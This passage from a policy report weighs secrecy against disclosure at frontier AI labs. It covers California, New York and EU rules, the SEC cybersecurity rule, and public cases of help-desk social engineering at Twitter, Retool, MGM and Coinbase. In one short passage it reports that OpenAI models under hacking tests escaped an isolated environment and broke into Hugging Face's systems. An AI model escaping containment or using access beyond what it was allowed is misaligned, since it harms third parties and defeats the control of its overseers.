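Changes to what labs publish are harder to link to security concerns. The Washington Times reported the clearest statement, in which Google DeepMind told US House lawmakers in 2023 that it was rethinking how to publish and share its work because of how China might use it. A year later, Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading labs had stopped publishing their algorithmic advances. Both statements are about research content, not researchers' names. A name missing from an author list or staff page is ambiguous evidence, because the person may have left, changed teams or asked for privacy.

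### Security or competition

Even when a restriction is well documented, its motive may be commercial. OpenAI tightened its security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). DeepSeek had allegedly trained that model on ChatGPT's output, a method called distillation. OpenAI said its overhaul was not a response to any single incident, as Design & Reuse reported. Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, so fingerprint scanners would not have prevented it. If DeepSeek did prompt the changes, it was probably because its model showed OpenAI how much it had to lose to a competitor.

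The two motives overlap because rivals and foreign states want many of the same secrets. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, writes that the hiring is meant to protect trade secrets. Constantin notes that Anthropic, in its share filing, warns that both state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its employees. Poaching adds to the overlap because, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to someone who knows the secrets. A lab that hides its best researchers from recruiters might therefore protect its secrets as well as save on salaries.

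The names a lab hides can indicate whether it is more worried about recruiters or attackers. Recruiters want talented researchers, whereas attackers who deceive staff often have more use for the people who reset accounts or approve access. A lab that removes author names from its papers but leaves its access administrators on a public page is probably thinking mainly of recruiters.

### What restriction costs

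Researchers get credit for their work by signing it. Universities and other employers cannot easily judge a researcher's work if they don't know who did it, so a lab that removes names asks its staff to rely on the lab's private opinion of them. Some researchers would want more money in return, and others would join a lab that let them publish.

Physicists had a similar dispute in 1939 and 1940, when Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep fission results from the Nazis and Niels Bohr insisted that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics". Aschenbrenner cites the dispute because secrecy eventually prevailed, in his view just in time. It is a poor precedent for withholding names, though a good one for withholding dangerous results, because Szilard wanted to hide measurements rather than the people who made them.

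Vaguer job advertisements would also make it harder to hire. Most of the counterintelligence jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, yet a former Secret Service agent said OpenAI and Anthropic struggle to fill them, according to Huxiu. A lab that treats researchers as suspects because of their origins may also lose them to rivals. Design & Reuse reports concern that the focus on Chinese espionage could encourage xenophobia in the industry.

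Restrictions inside a lab make collaboration harder. Some OpenAI employees struggled to do their jobs under the tenting rules because people had access to either "everything or nothing", as Maginative reported. The company has since refined the system. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety research as well as work on capabilities, which is a problem for anyone who wants secrecy in order to make AI safer.

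Critics also worry about how secrecy affects international relations and public trust. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a matter of national security helps bring about the dangerous rivalry Aschenbrenner describes. Secrecy also makes it harder to believe a lab that disciplines its own critics. For example, outsiders cannot easily judge OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers because the material it accused them of sharing is confidential, as Riley reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (2026).

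## The case for telling different audiences different things

A lab can show confidential material to some outsiders without making it public. For example, a regulator could read the documents in the dispute over OpenAI's three researchers and tell the public whether the company's account was fair. Tiered disclosure applies this idea to a lab's safety and security practices by giving the public a summary and vetted auditors or regulators more detail. The public learns what the lab has promised, how its tests came out and which senior people are responsible. Auditors and regulators also learn operational details, such as who can access the model weights and how the help desk checks a caller's identity.

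Telling different audiences different things would settle much of the disagreement between advocates of openness and advocates of restriction. Advocates of openness mostly want labs to disclose commitments, results and a few senior names, while advocates of restriction worry most about details that would help an impostor or a recruiter. Where they disagree about disclosing a particular fact, such as a reporting line two levels down, an auditor can confirm that the line exists and the lab can keep the manager's name private.

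### Structured transparency

This position draws its theory largely from research on privacy. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues argued that people often have to choose between secrecy and exposure only because they share information clumsily. Someone who needs one answer receives a whole document, which answers many other questions too, and can then copy it. Structured transparency means controlling who can learn what, and for which purpose, so that people get the answer they need without the other information.

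Suppose the public wants to know whether a stranger could talk a lab's help desk into resetting an account. An auditor makes 300 test calls and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1%. The lab can publish that figure without revealing its procedure or the name of the firm that runs the desk.

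Trask and colleagues break such an arrangement into five parts, and each can fail here. The auditor should see no more of the lab's procedure than the test requires (input privacy), and the published figure should not let readers work out the procedure (output privacy). Someone must confirm that the auditor called the real help desk and not a specially prepared one (input verification), and that the auditor counted correctly (output verification). Finally, the parties must agree on who can change these rules (flow governance), or a lab could cancel the test after a bad result.

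Several groups now want the law to give outside auditors this role. Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored California's SB 813, under which the state can designate independent verification organisations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes them as "super-auditors" that can assess whether a model exceeds the minimum legal requirements. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing of frontier labs, praised the "strong auditing provisions" of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the same bill because it would license independent organisations to judge a lab's safety framework rather than write detailed technical standards into law. That also makes sense for security, since attackers could learn what to expect from a statute that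 prescribed particular controls.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the law that comes closest to this position. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

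Each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Two of the ten required topics are directly relevant to organisational transparency. The company must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure it follows the framework, and how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties".

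A company can meet both requirements without giving much detail. It can describe its governance without naming anyone, publishing an organisation chart or giving the size of a team. A general account of its practices meets the security requirement, because SB 53 sets no level of protection and requires only a description of how the company "approaches" the subject. The law therefore makes the company's commitments public but lets the company decide whether to name the people responsible for them. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

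When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Other information goes confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, companies must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries matter because staff may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The state's public records law does not apply to either kind of report, and the office must limit access to the internal-use reports to staff with "a specific need to know". From 2027 the office will produce an annual report of combined, anonymous information about the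 incidents.

A company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for the secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. For example, a lab could black out the name of the firm that runs its help desk and state that it had withheld a supplier's name for cybersecurity reasons. Readers would still know what kind of fact was missing, and could object if the lab gave the same reason for withholding a failed test.

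SB 53 leaves a gap here because it does not require the company to send the unredacted version to anyone. No official approves redactions beforehand or routinely compares the two versions afterwards. The company must keep the unredacted version, which will help an investigator who later demands it, but under tiered disclosure someone is supposed to be reading that version all along.

### New York and Europe

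New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed those amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

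The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's grounds for redaction and the duties to explain redactions and keep the full text. It is stricter in other ways. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, listing their owners and the names and contact details of three people who will answer official inquiries. This is tiered disclosure of names, since only the regulator needs someone to call. But if the list leaked, a caller posing as the regulator would know whom to ask for.

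The original act also let companies remove personal information from their published protocols, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. The amended act no longer lists personal information as a separate ground for redaction. A company withholding an engineer's name would probably have to cite cybersecurity, which seems reasonable if the engineer can access the model weights but less so otherwise.

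The European Union relies more on the regulator. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, unredacted access to their safety framework and to a report on each of their most capable models. They have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office therefore sees the full version, which SB 53 only requires companies to keep, but companies have a weaker duty to publish than under SB 53.

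| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | AI Act duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Framework "in detail" and the same summaries | Summaries, where necessary |
| What the regulator gets in confidence | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Full framework and model reports, incident reports |
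| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Is theft of weights reportable in itself? | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

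### Proposals in Congress

Congress has considered replacing the state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. In June, House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which reworked part of that draft and narrowed the override. The bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Capitol Releases. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires independent audits.

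In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a different bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If either bill passes, the balance between public and confidential disclosure could change again. SB 53 partly provides for this by letting the state accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents.

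California has begun to build its own AI auditing system. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and, from then on, bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits the bill covers. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### Objections and amendments

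Business groups opposed several of these laws, but the danger from attackers does not seem to have been their main reason. The software trade association BSA, for example, objected to SB 813 on grounds of cost and competence. It argued that the bill would favour particular auditing methods before the field had matured, and that the credibility of the whole system depended on the quality of the auditors. It also feared that California's rules would diverge from national and international standards.

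The security argument is easier to find in SB 53's text and in how the bill changed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the bill as it stood in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed it. That version would have required companies to publish their assessments of risk from internal use and describe their cybersecurity practices "in specific detail". Under the final law, the assessments go to the state in confidence, and the law no longer requires specific detail about cybersecurity. The Legislature justified the confidentiality by finding that such reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The grounds for redaction were already in the July version.

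It is hard to say how much of this change was due to security concerns. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Newsom signed the bill only after it had been softened to overcome industry pressure. At least one amendment does nothing to keep information from attackers. The July version required companies to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights to the attorney general. Under the final law, a theft of weights is reportable in itself only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign agency could copy a model and the lab might have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. The thief would already know about the theft, and the state could have kept the report confidential, as it does with others.

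In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. KQED found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because nobody was hurt and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Tiered disclosure also fails if the rules for the confidential tier are too narrow to cover an event like this.

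### The SEC's cybersecurity rule

A version of this argument is better documented in the debate over a US rule for public companies. In March 2022 the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed requiring companies to tell investors much more about their cybersecurity. Many commenters replied that detailed disclosures would give attackers a roadmap. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2023 but required less detail than it had proposed.

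The SEC's proposal would have required companies to describe their cybersecurity "policies and procedures". The final rule requires them to describe their "processes", and the SEC said it changed the wording partly to avoid disclosure of operational details that attackers could use. Companies must say whether they use outside firms to assess or manage their cybersecurity risks, but need not name them. A lab following this rule could keep its help-desk supplier's name private, but would still reveal that it depends on outsiders. Companies must also identify the management positions or committees responsible for cybersecurity and describe the relevant expertise. The SEC dropped a proposal to require companies to name any directors who were cybersecurity experts, though mainly because it accepted that boards could do their job without such an expert.

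The US Securities and Exchange Commission made a similar compromise on incidents. A company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The proposed rule would have required the company to say whether it had fixed the problem. The final rule focuses on the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its effect on the business. Companies can leave out technical details of their systems or weaknesses if disclosing them would hinder the response, and the US Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

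No publicly known attack appears to have been traced to one of the annual descriptions, but this is weak evidence that they are harmless, because victims seldom learn what an attacker read beforehand. The descriptions also tend to be so general that neither attackers nor investors can learn much from them.

Criminals did exploit the duty to report incidents. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. The duty had not yet taken effect, so the complaint had no legal basis, but it showed how a deadline could add to the pressure on a victim to pay. In May 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw the incident rule, partly because criminals were using it for extortion. The gang exploited the timing of a disclosure and needed none of the detail about defences in the commenters'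 roadmap. A lab regulator can avoid this problem by receiving incident reports in confidence and publishing them later, which is roughly what California does.

### Breaches at the regulator

Tiered disclosure moves sensitive information to places that attackers can also reach. In 2016, for example, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and took companies' unpublished results. The agency later alleged that traders had made at least $4.1 million from them. In January 2024, about three weeks after the SEC's incident rule took effect for most companies, someone took over the agency's account on the social network X by getting a phone carrier to move the linked number to another device and then resetting the password. Months earlier, SEC staff had asked X to switch off the account's second login check.

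Each extra recipient of a sensitive report makes a leak more likely. Suppose a lab sends the same detailed security report to four regulators and one auditor, and each has an independent 2% chance of losing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or nearly 10%. The lab could reduce this risk by sending most of them a summary, or by having them read the full report on its premises instead of giving them copies. SB 53 partly follows the first approach, since the summaries labs send to the state are less useful to a thief than the full assessments.

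### Auditors who need the lab's permission

An auditor can examine only what the lab provides, and reading on the lab's premises makes this weakness worse. A lab that controls the room, the computers and the list of documents can steer the audit without lying. If the lab also chooses and pays the auditor, it may not rehire a firm that asks awkward questions. A state registry can exclude incompetent auditors, but it does not by itself give a competent one the right to open a particular file. Structured transparency requires someone to verify that the information is genuine, and without a legal right of access, the verifier has to rely heavily on the lab.

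Regulators have more power, but they may also struggle to get answers. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and others. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and has published a technical report and an independent one. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If they are true, OpenAI withheld the kind of detail that tiered disclosure reserves for regulators, and the public learned of this only because Bonta sued.

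Confidential oversight can also hide the regulator's own failings. A nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued the Trump administration for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. A regulator could address much of this complaint without helping attackers by disclosing which types of document it receives, how often it asks for more and how often a lab refuses.

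## Attacks on technology firms and where the attackers got their information

Anyone who wants labs to withhold details, from everybody or only from the public, assumes that attackers rely on what firms publish. If attackers get the same facts elsewhere, a lab that hides them loses some accountability for little added security. Seven attacks and campaigns between 2020 and 2026 help test this assumption. Most of the victims were technology companies, and one ran casinos.

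Public staff information means names, job titles, team structures and photographs that anyone can look up. A case counts as "shown" if the victim or an investigator traced particular facts to a public source. It counts as "suspected" if the attackers had such facts but nobody established the source, or if the only evidence comes from the attackers. It counts as "absent" if the published accounts explain the attack without any such facts, although the attackers may have looked some up.

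### Callers who knew the company

On July 15, 2020, hackers led by a 17-year-old took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other famous people. They asked followers to send bitcoin, promised to double it, and kept more than $118,000. According to TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure*, New York's Department of Financial Services found that the hackers had phoned several employees, claiming to be from the IT help desk. They offered to fix a problem with the VPN, the software that staff used to reach company systems from home. VPN problems had been common since Twitter switched to remote work, so the callers didn't need to know whether a particular employee had one.

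The callers sent employees to a copy of Twitter's login page, then entered the employees' login details on the real one. This triggered a second check on the employees' phones. The callers needed only one employee to believe them, and some approved the check, although others reported the calls to Twitter's fraud team.

Before the attack, the hackers learned the basic functions and titles of Twitter's employees so they could impersonate the IT department more convincingly, according to *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green's summary of the DFS findings. TechTarget adds that they used personal information about the people they called. Neither account states where the hackers got this information. Job titles are easy to find on professional networking sites, but the personal details could equally have come from a data broker or an old leak, so this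 case counts as suspected.

In the 2020 Twitter attack, the hackers got their most valuable information from inside the company. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) says that some of the employees they first deceived could not use the tools for managing accounts. The hackers used these employees' logins to read about Twitter's internal processes, then targeted colleagues who did have the tools. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. The hackers apparently had not learned beforehand which employees had the access they wanted, so they needed an extra step, but the whole takeover still took only about a day.

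The DFS also found that Twitter had had no chief information security officer since December 2019. Advocates of openness would want such a vacancy to be public, and the hackers did not need to know about it to carry out their attack.

Three years later, a caller to Retool, which makes software for building internal business tools, seemed to know much more. According to Retool's account, several employees received texts on August 27, 2023, that appeared to come from a colleague in IT and described an account problem that could affect their health insurance. Almost all ignored the texts, but one employee logged in to a fake page. The attacker then phoned that employee and obtained another one-time code, which let the attacker add a device of their own to the employee's login. Because Google's authenticator app had copied the employee's other codes to the cloud, the attacker could then reach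 Retool's internal systems.

The attacker took over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry. Retool reversed the takeovers but gave no figure for anyone's losses.

Retool says the caller was "familiar with the floor plan of the office, coworkers, and internal processes", but does not explain how. Coworkers' names are often public. A floor plan could come from office photographs, a visitor or a former employee. Internal processes are harder to find publicly, though a caller can learn them from other employees, as the FBI and CISA describe in their advisory on the criminal group Scattered Spider. The attacker also had employees' phone numbers, which few companies publish, as did the people who texted staff at Twilio and Cloudflare in 2022. The texts to Retool's employees arrived soon after the company announced that it was moving its logins to a new service, but Retool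 does not establish whether the attacker knew about the move or the timing was a coincidence. Public information may have supplied some of this knowledge, so Retool's case also counts as suspected.

Retool said that the caller had imitated a real employee's voice with a deepfake, but a victim has some reason to make its attacker sound formidable. *How Google Authenticator Made One Company's Network Breach Much, Much Worse*, an article on Packet Storm, calls the deepfake claim "completely unverified" and suggests that it may distract readers from Retool's own mistake of relying on codes that an employee could read out over the phone. The remark about the floor plan is easier to believe because it doesn't make the company look better, though it rests on one deceived employee's memory of a call.

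### The LinkedIn story

In September 2023 an attack led MGM Resorts to shut down many of its systems. SecurityWeek reported that the disruption affected its casinos, hotel bookings, restaurant reservations and digital room keys. An account soon spread that the attackers had only needed to "hop on LinkedIn, find an employee, then call the Help Desk" and talk for ten minutes. If that is true, it is the clearest known case of public staff information leading to a serious attack.

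The story about the MGM Resorts attack comes from a social media post by vx-underground, which collects malware samples and had not investigated the attack for MGM. Cyber Security Hub's *A full timeline of the MGM Resorts cyber attack* reports that vx-underground named its source as "the threat actors themselves", meaning the ransomware gang ALPHV or one of its subgroups. MGM did not comment on the claim at the time.

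ALPHV then published a statement saying that it had not previously claimed responsibility, privately or publicly, and criticising journalists for reporting that it had. The blogger Dissent (2023), in *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting*, asked whether anyone from the gang had really spoken to vx-underground, which had not retracted its post. ALPHV and vx-underground could both be telling the truth if a member of a subgroup talked without the gang's knowledge. Alternatively, ALPHV may have lied, or someone uninvolved in the attack may have fooled vx-underground.

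The original source is therefore an anonymous person who may not have taken part in the attack. Even a real attacker would have had a motive to exaggerate how easy it was, since a story about breaching a huge company with one short phone call humiliates the victim and frightens the next one. Victims, in turn, have a motive to make an intrusion sound difficult.

The method is plausible. The FBI and CISA describe Scattered Spider searching social media for employees' roles and then calling help desks. After an earlier wave of phone attacks, Cluley wrote in *Warn your staff about phone spear phishing attacks, as reports rise* that LinkedIn was more valuable to criminals researching a company than to job seekers. That plausibility also explains why so many people repeated the story without checking it, but it adds no evidence about MGM, so this case is only suspected.

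If the attackers did find the MGM employee on LinkedIn, removing every name from MGM's website would not have stopped them, because people write their own LinkedIn profiles. A proper identity check at the help desk would have stopped them wherever they got the name.

### Facts and access for sale

The strongest official statement that attackers use public staff information comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts. Its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) covers Lapsus$, a loose group that attacked dozens of companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022, and several similar groups. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. The Board wrote that attackers used "publicly available data about targets", including employees' profile pictures and department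 structures, to impersonate staff.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's footnote for this sentence cites a blog post by Microsoft (2022), which investigated Lapsus$ and was also one of its victims. Microsoft wrote that the group used "previously gathered information", such as profile pictures, when it called help desks, but did not say that this information was public. It also wrote that Lapsus$ used social engineering to learn about employees, team structures and help desks, which suggests that the group got some of this information by asking for it. The Board makes the same point elsewhere in its review.

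A profile picture can come from a public page or an internal directory. The Board consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals, so it may have had other grounds for writing "publicly", but it did not cite them. Although this is the best evidence in any of the seven cases, it does not trace a particular fact to a public source.

Lapsus$ and the related groups also relied on information that no company publishes. They bought working logins from criminal marketplaces and used password-stealing malware. Some posed as police officers and sent service providers fake emergency requests for people's data. The Board learned of at least 112 internet domains that attackers had used to send such requests. Microsoft found that Lapsus$ callers could answer help desk security questions such as "mother's maiden name". Deleting a lab's staff page would not make those answers harder to find.

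Once inside a network, Lapsus$ consistently used a freely available tool to list every user and group. This helped it see whose accounts had the most privileges, which published organisation charts don't show.

Lapsus$ also advertised for insiders on the messaging service Telegram, where it had tens of thousands of followers. It offered to pay employees to hand over their logins and approve the sign-in prompts that followed. It offered as much as $20,000 a week for access to several phone companies, where it wanted to carry out SIM swaps. A SIM swap moves a victim's number to the attacker's phone, which then receives the victim's login codes. Microsoft confirmed that the group had entered some organisations through employees it had recruited.

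An attacker who advertises for insiders, as Lapsus$ did on Telegram, doesn't need to find out whom to bribe, because willing employees make the approach. Hiding a staff list would therefore not have stopped Lapsus$. It might do more against an intelligence service, which wants to stay unnoticed for years and so cannot easily advertise in public.

The attackers whom the Board studied took about 37 gigabytes of source code, covering more than 250 projects, from one technology company and 190 gigabytes from another. They stole and deleted 50 terabytes of data, including a COVID-19 database, from a government agency outside the United States. The Board could not determine the total damage. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that anyone paid Lapsus$ a ransom, but other experts said that some victims had.

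Microsoft was calm about losing source code to Lapsus$. It said that the group had compromised a single account and that the company "does not rely on the secrecy of code as a security measure", which is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to software. A frontier lab could not be as relaxed, because its training code contains algorithmic insights that are valuable to a competitor even if they don't help anyone break into a system.

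Bribery did more measurable damage at Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), criminals bribed a group of overseas support agents to copy customer data. SecurityWeek, citing the company's regulatory filing, reported that the data covered less than 1% of the customers who made transactions each month. The agents did not expose passwords, private keys or funds. The criminals wanted the personal details to pose convincingly as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money.

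The criminals demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase estimated the cost of repairing the damage and reimbursing customers at $180 million to $400 million, nine to twenty times the ransom demand. Coinbase also fired the people involved and said it would open a new support centre in the United States.

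Coinbase attributed the theft to cash offers, and its account does not mention the criminals researching particular agents. They do seem to have known to look for outsourcing companies. Customers have sued TaskUs, one such company, for negligence in protecting their data, and TaskUs says the claims are without merit. A person familiar with the incident told Fortune (2025) that the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully.

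The Cyber Safety Review Board had described the same approach in a January 2022 attack. An attacker took control of a support contractor's computer at an outsourcing company to reach a software supplier's internal tools and, through them, the supplier's customers. Attackers like these benefit from knowing which company does the support work, and that company may advertise the relationship even if its client keeps it private.

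### Calls that needed little research

Some phone scams require almost no information about the person who answers. Since October 2024, criminals have phoned companies that keep customer records with Salesforce, a business software provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes how the callers pose as IT support and persuade an employee to approve an application that looks like one of Salesforce's own tools. The application then copies the company's records. In every case Google observed, the attackers manipulated people rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce.

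According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances* (2025), the callers commonly ring a company's call centre and say they are dealing with a company-wide connection problem and need to close an automatically generated ticket. This pretext works on whoever answers, because call centre staff have to take calls from strangers and are there to help. Neither Google nor the FBI mentions any research on individual employees. Google noticed that the victims often worked in the English-speaking branches of multinational companies, but choosing targets by language and location doesn't require information about individuals.

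Google was itself a victim in June 2025. The attackers reached a database of contact details and notes on small and medium-sized businesses before Google cut off their access. The company described the stolen data as "basic and largely publicly available business information". Other victims lost more, and some received extortion demands, sometimes months after the theft. Neither Google nor the FBI gave a total for the losses.

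In August 2025 a different group stole data from Salesforce customers without phoning anyone. The FBI found that the group had used stolen access tokens, a kind of digital key, belonging to a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. No policy on staff pages would have affected this attack.

Attackers have continued to use this method in 2026. Microsoft (2026) has tracked intrusions since May in which attackers impersonate a trusted party, add their own login method to the victim's account, and then download files and email, apparently with automated tools. The attackers use passkeys, a phishing-resistant login method that many companies are introducing, as their pretext. A company-wide login change gives a stranger a reason to contact any employee, much as Retool's move to a new login service made a message about accounts less surprising. Microsoft's summary begins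 with the impersonation, so it does not establish how the attackers chose their targets.

Storm-2949, another group that Microsoft tracks, is more selective. Windows Report's *Microsoft Warns Storm-2949 Is Stealing Data From Microsoft 365 And Azure* describes it as focusing on people with special access, including IT staff and senior leaders. It must first identify these people. Leaders' names are usually public, and IT staff often describe their jobs on networking sites, but neither account establishes that the group used such sources. Once inside, it searched the victims' files for IT documents on remote access, as Twitter's attackers had searched the intranet.

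### Counting the cases

| Case | What the attackers knew about staff | Where they learned it | What they obtained | Reported cost | Public staff information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Functions, titles, personal details | Unknown at first, later Twitter's intranet | Support tools and 45 accounts to tweet from | Over $118,000, taken from users | Suspected |
| Lapsus$ and related groups, 2021–22 | Photographs, team structures, answers to security questions | Public sources according to the Board, plus deception, fake police requests and internal directories | Source code and other data | No reliable total | Suspected |
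| MGM Resorts, 2023 | An employee's identity, if the story is true | LinkedIn, on the word of an anonymous source | Access to internal systems | Disruption to hotels and casinos | Suspected |
| Retool, 2023 | Coworkers, floor plan, internal processes | Unknown | 27 customers' accounts | No figure | Suspected |
| Coinbase, disclosed 2025 | Which support agents would take a bribe | Unknown, with access bought for cash | Data on under 1% of monthly users | $180 million to $400 million | Absent |
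| Salesforce customers, 2024–25 | Little or nothing about individuals | A pretext that suits any employee | Customer records, including Google's business contacts | No total | Absent |
| Cloud accounts, from May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Files and email | No figure | Unclear |

The attackers are not shown to have used public information about staff in any of the seven cases. They are suspected of using it in four, the accounts of two others do not mention it, and the 2026 campaign is unclear. Storm-2949 would be a fifth suspected case. A reader who trusts the Cyber Safety Review Board's wording over its footnote would conclude that Lapsus$ did use such information.

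On this evidence, attackers often want facts about staff, but it is unclear whether they need the victim to publish them. No victim named its own website as the source. Two cases showed the least sign of public staff information, and in one of them, which had the largest reported cost, the criminals paid for access. Advocates of restriction can still point out that four of the seven attacks involved the kind of fact found on a staff page, and that attackers have no reason to buy information that is freely available.

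The count is also weaker evidence than it seems, because firms rarely learn how an attacker chose a target. A company can log an intruder opening an intranet page but cannot see a stranger reading an employee's LinkedIn profile. Investigators are therefore much more likely to find out what attackers read after breaking in than what they read beforehand. If public staff information helped in 80% of attacks, and victims could establish this one time in ten, each case would have an 8% chance of being counted as one where such information was shown to help. The chance of finding no such cases among seven independent attacks would be 0.92^7, or about 56%. A count of zero is therefore consistent with attackers using public information most of the time.

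Firms that do learn how an attacker chose a target may not publish it. The Cyber Safety Review Board approached organisations that had disclosed attacks, and some still declined to take part. The board also complained of chronic underreporting. Nobody has compared the seven cases with similar firms that published less about their staff, and an attacker who gave up because they could not find a name to use would not appear in any report.

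## Attacks on AI labs and the people around them

Nobody has shown that any of those attackers was looking for AI research. Google trains frontier models, but the callers who deceived its staff took contact details for small businesses. A spy who wants a lab's methods might choose targets more carefully, and so find what the lab publishes about its staff more useful.

The public record of attacks on AI labs is short, and much of it consists of untried criminal charges or reports by companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. This section uses the same ratings as the earlier cases (shown, suspected and absent). As in those cases, victims seldom learn what an attacker read beforehand.

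### Emails to a handful of staff

In May 2024 a Chinese-speaking hacking group sent a phishing email to fewer than ten people, all tied to one "leading U.S.-based artificial intelligence organization". Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* reported the campaign, citing research by the security company Proofpoint, which did not name the organisation. The sender used a free email account, posed as someone having trouble with an AI tool at work, and attached a zip file that supposedly held the details and contained malware.

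In October 2024 OpenAI described very similar emails in a report on the misuse of its models. A suspected Chinese group called SweetSpecter had written to OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support and attaching a zip file containing malware. Proofpoint had given the group in its own report almost the same name, so the two reports probably describe one campaign. OpenAI said its defences had stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes, but a lab's filters do not protect employees' personal accounts.

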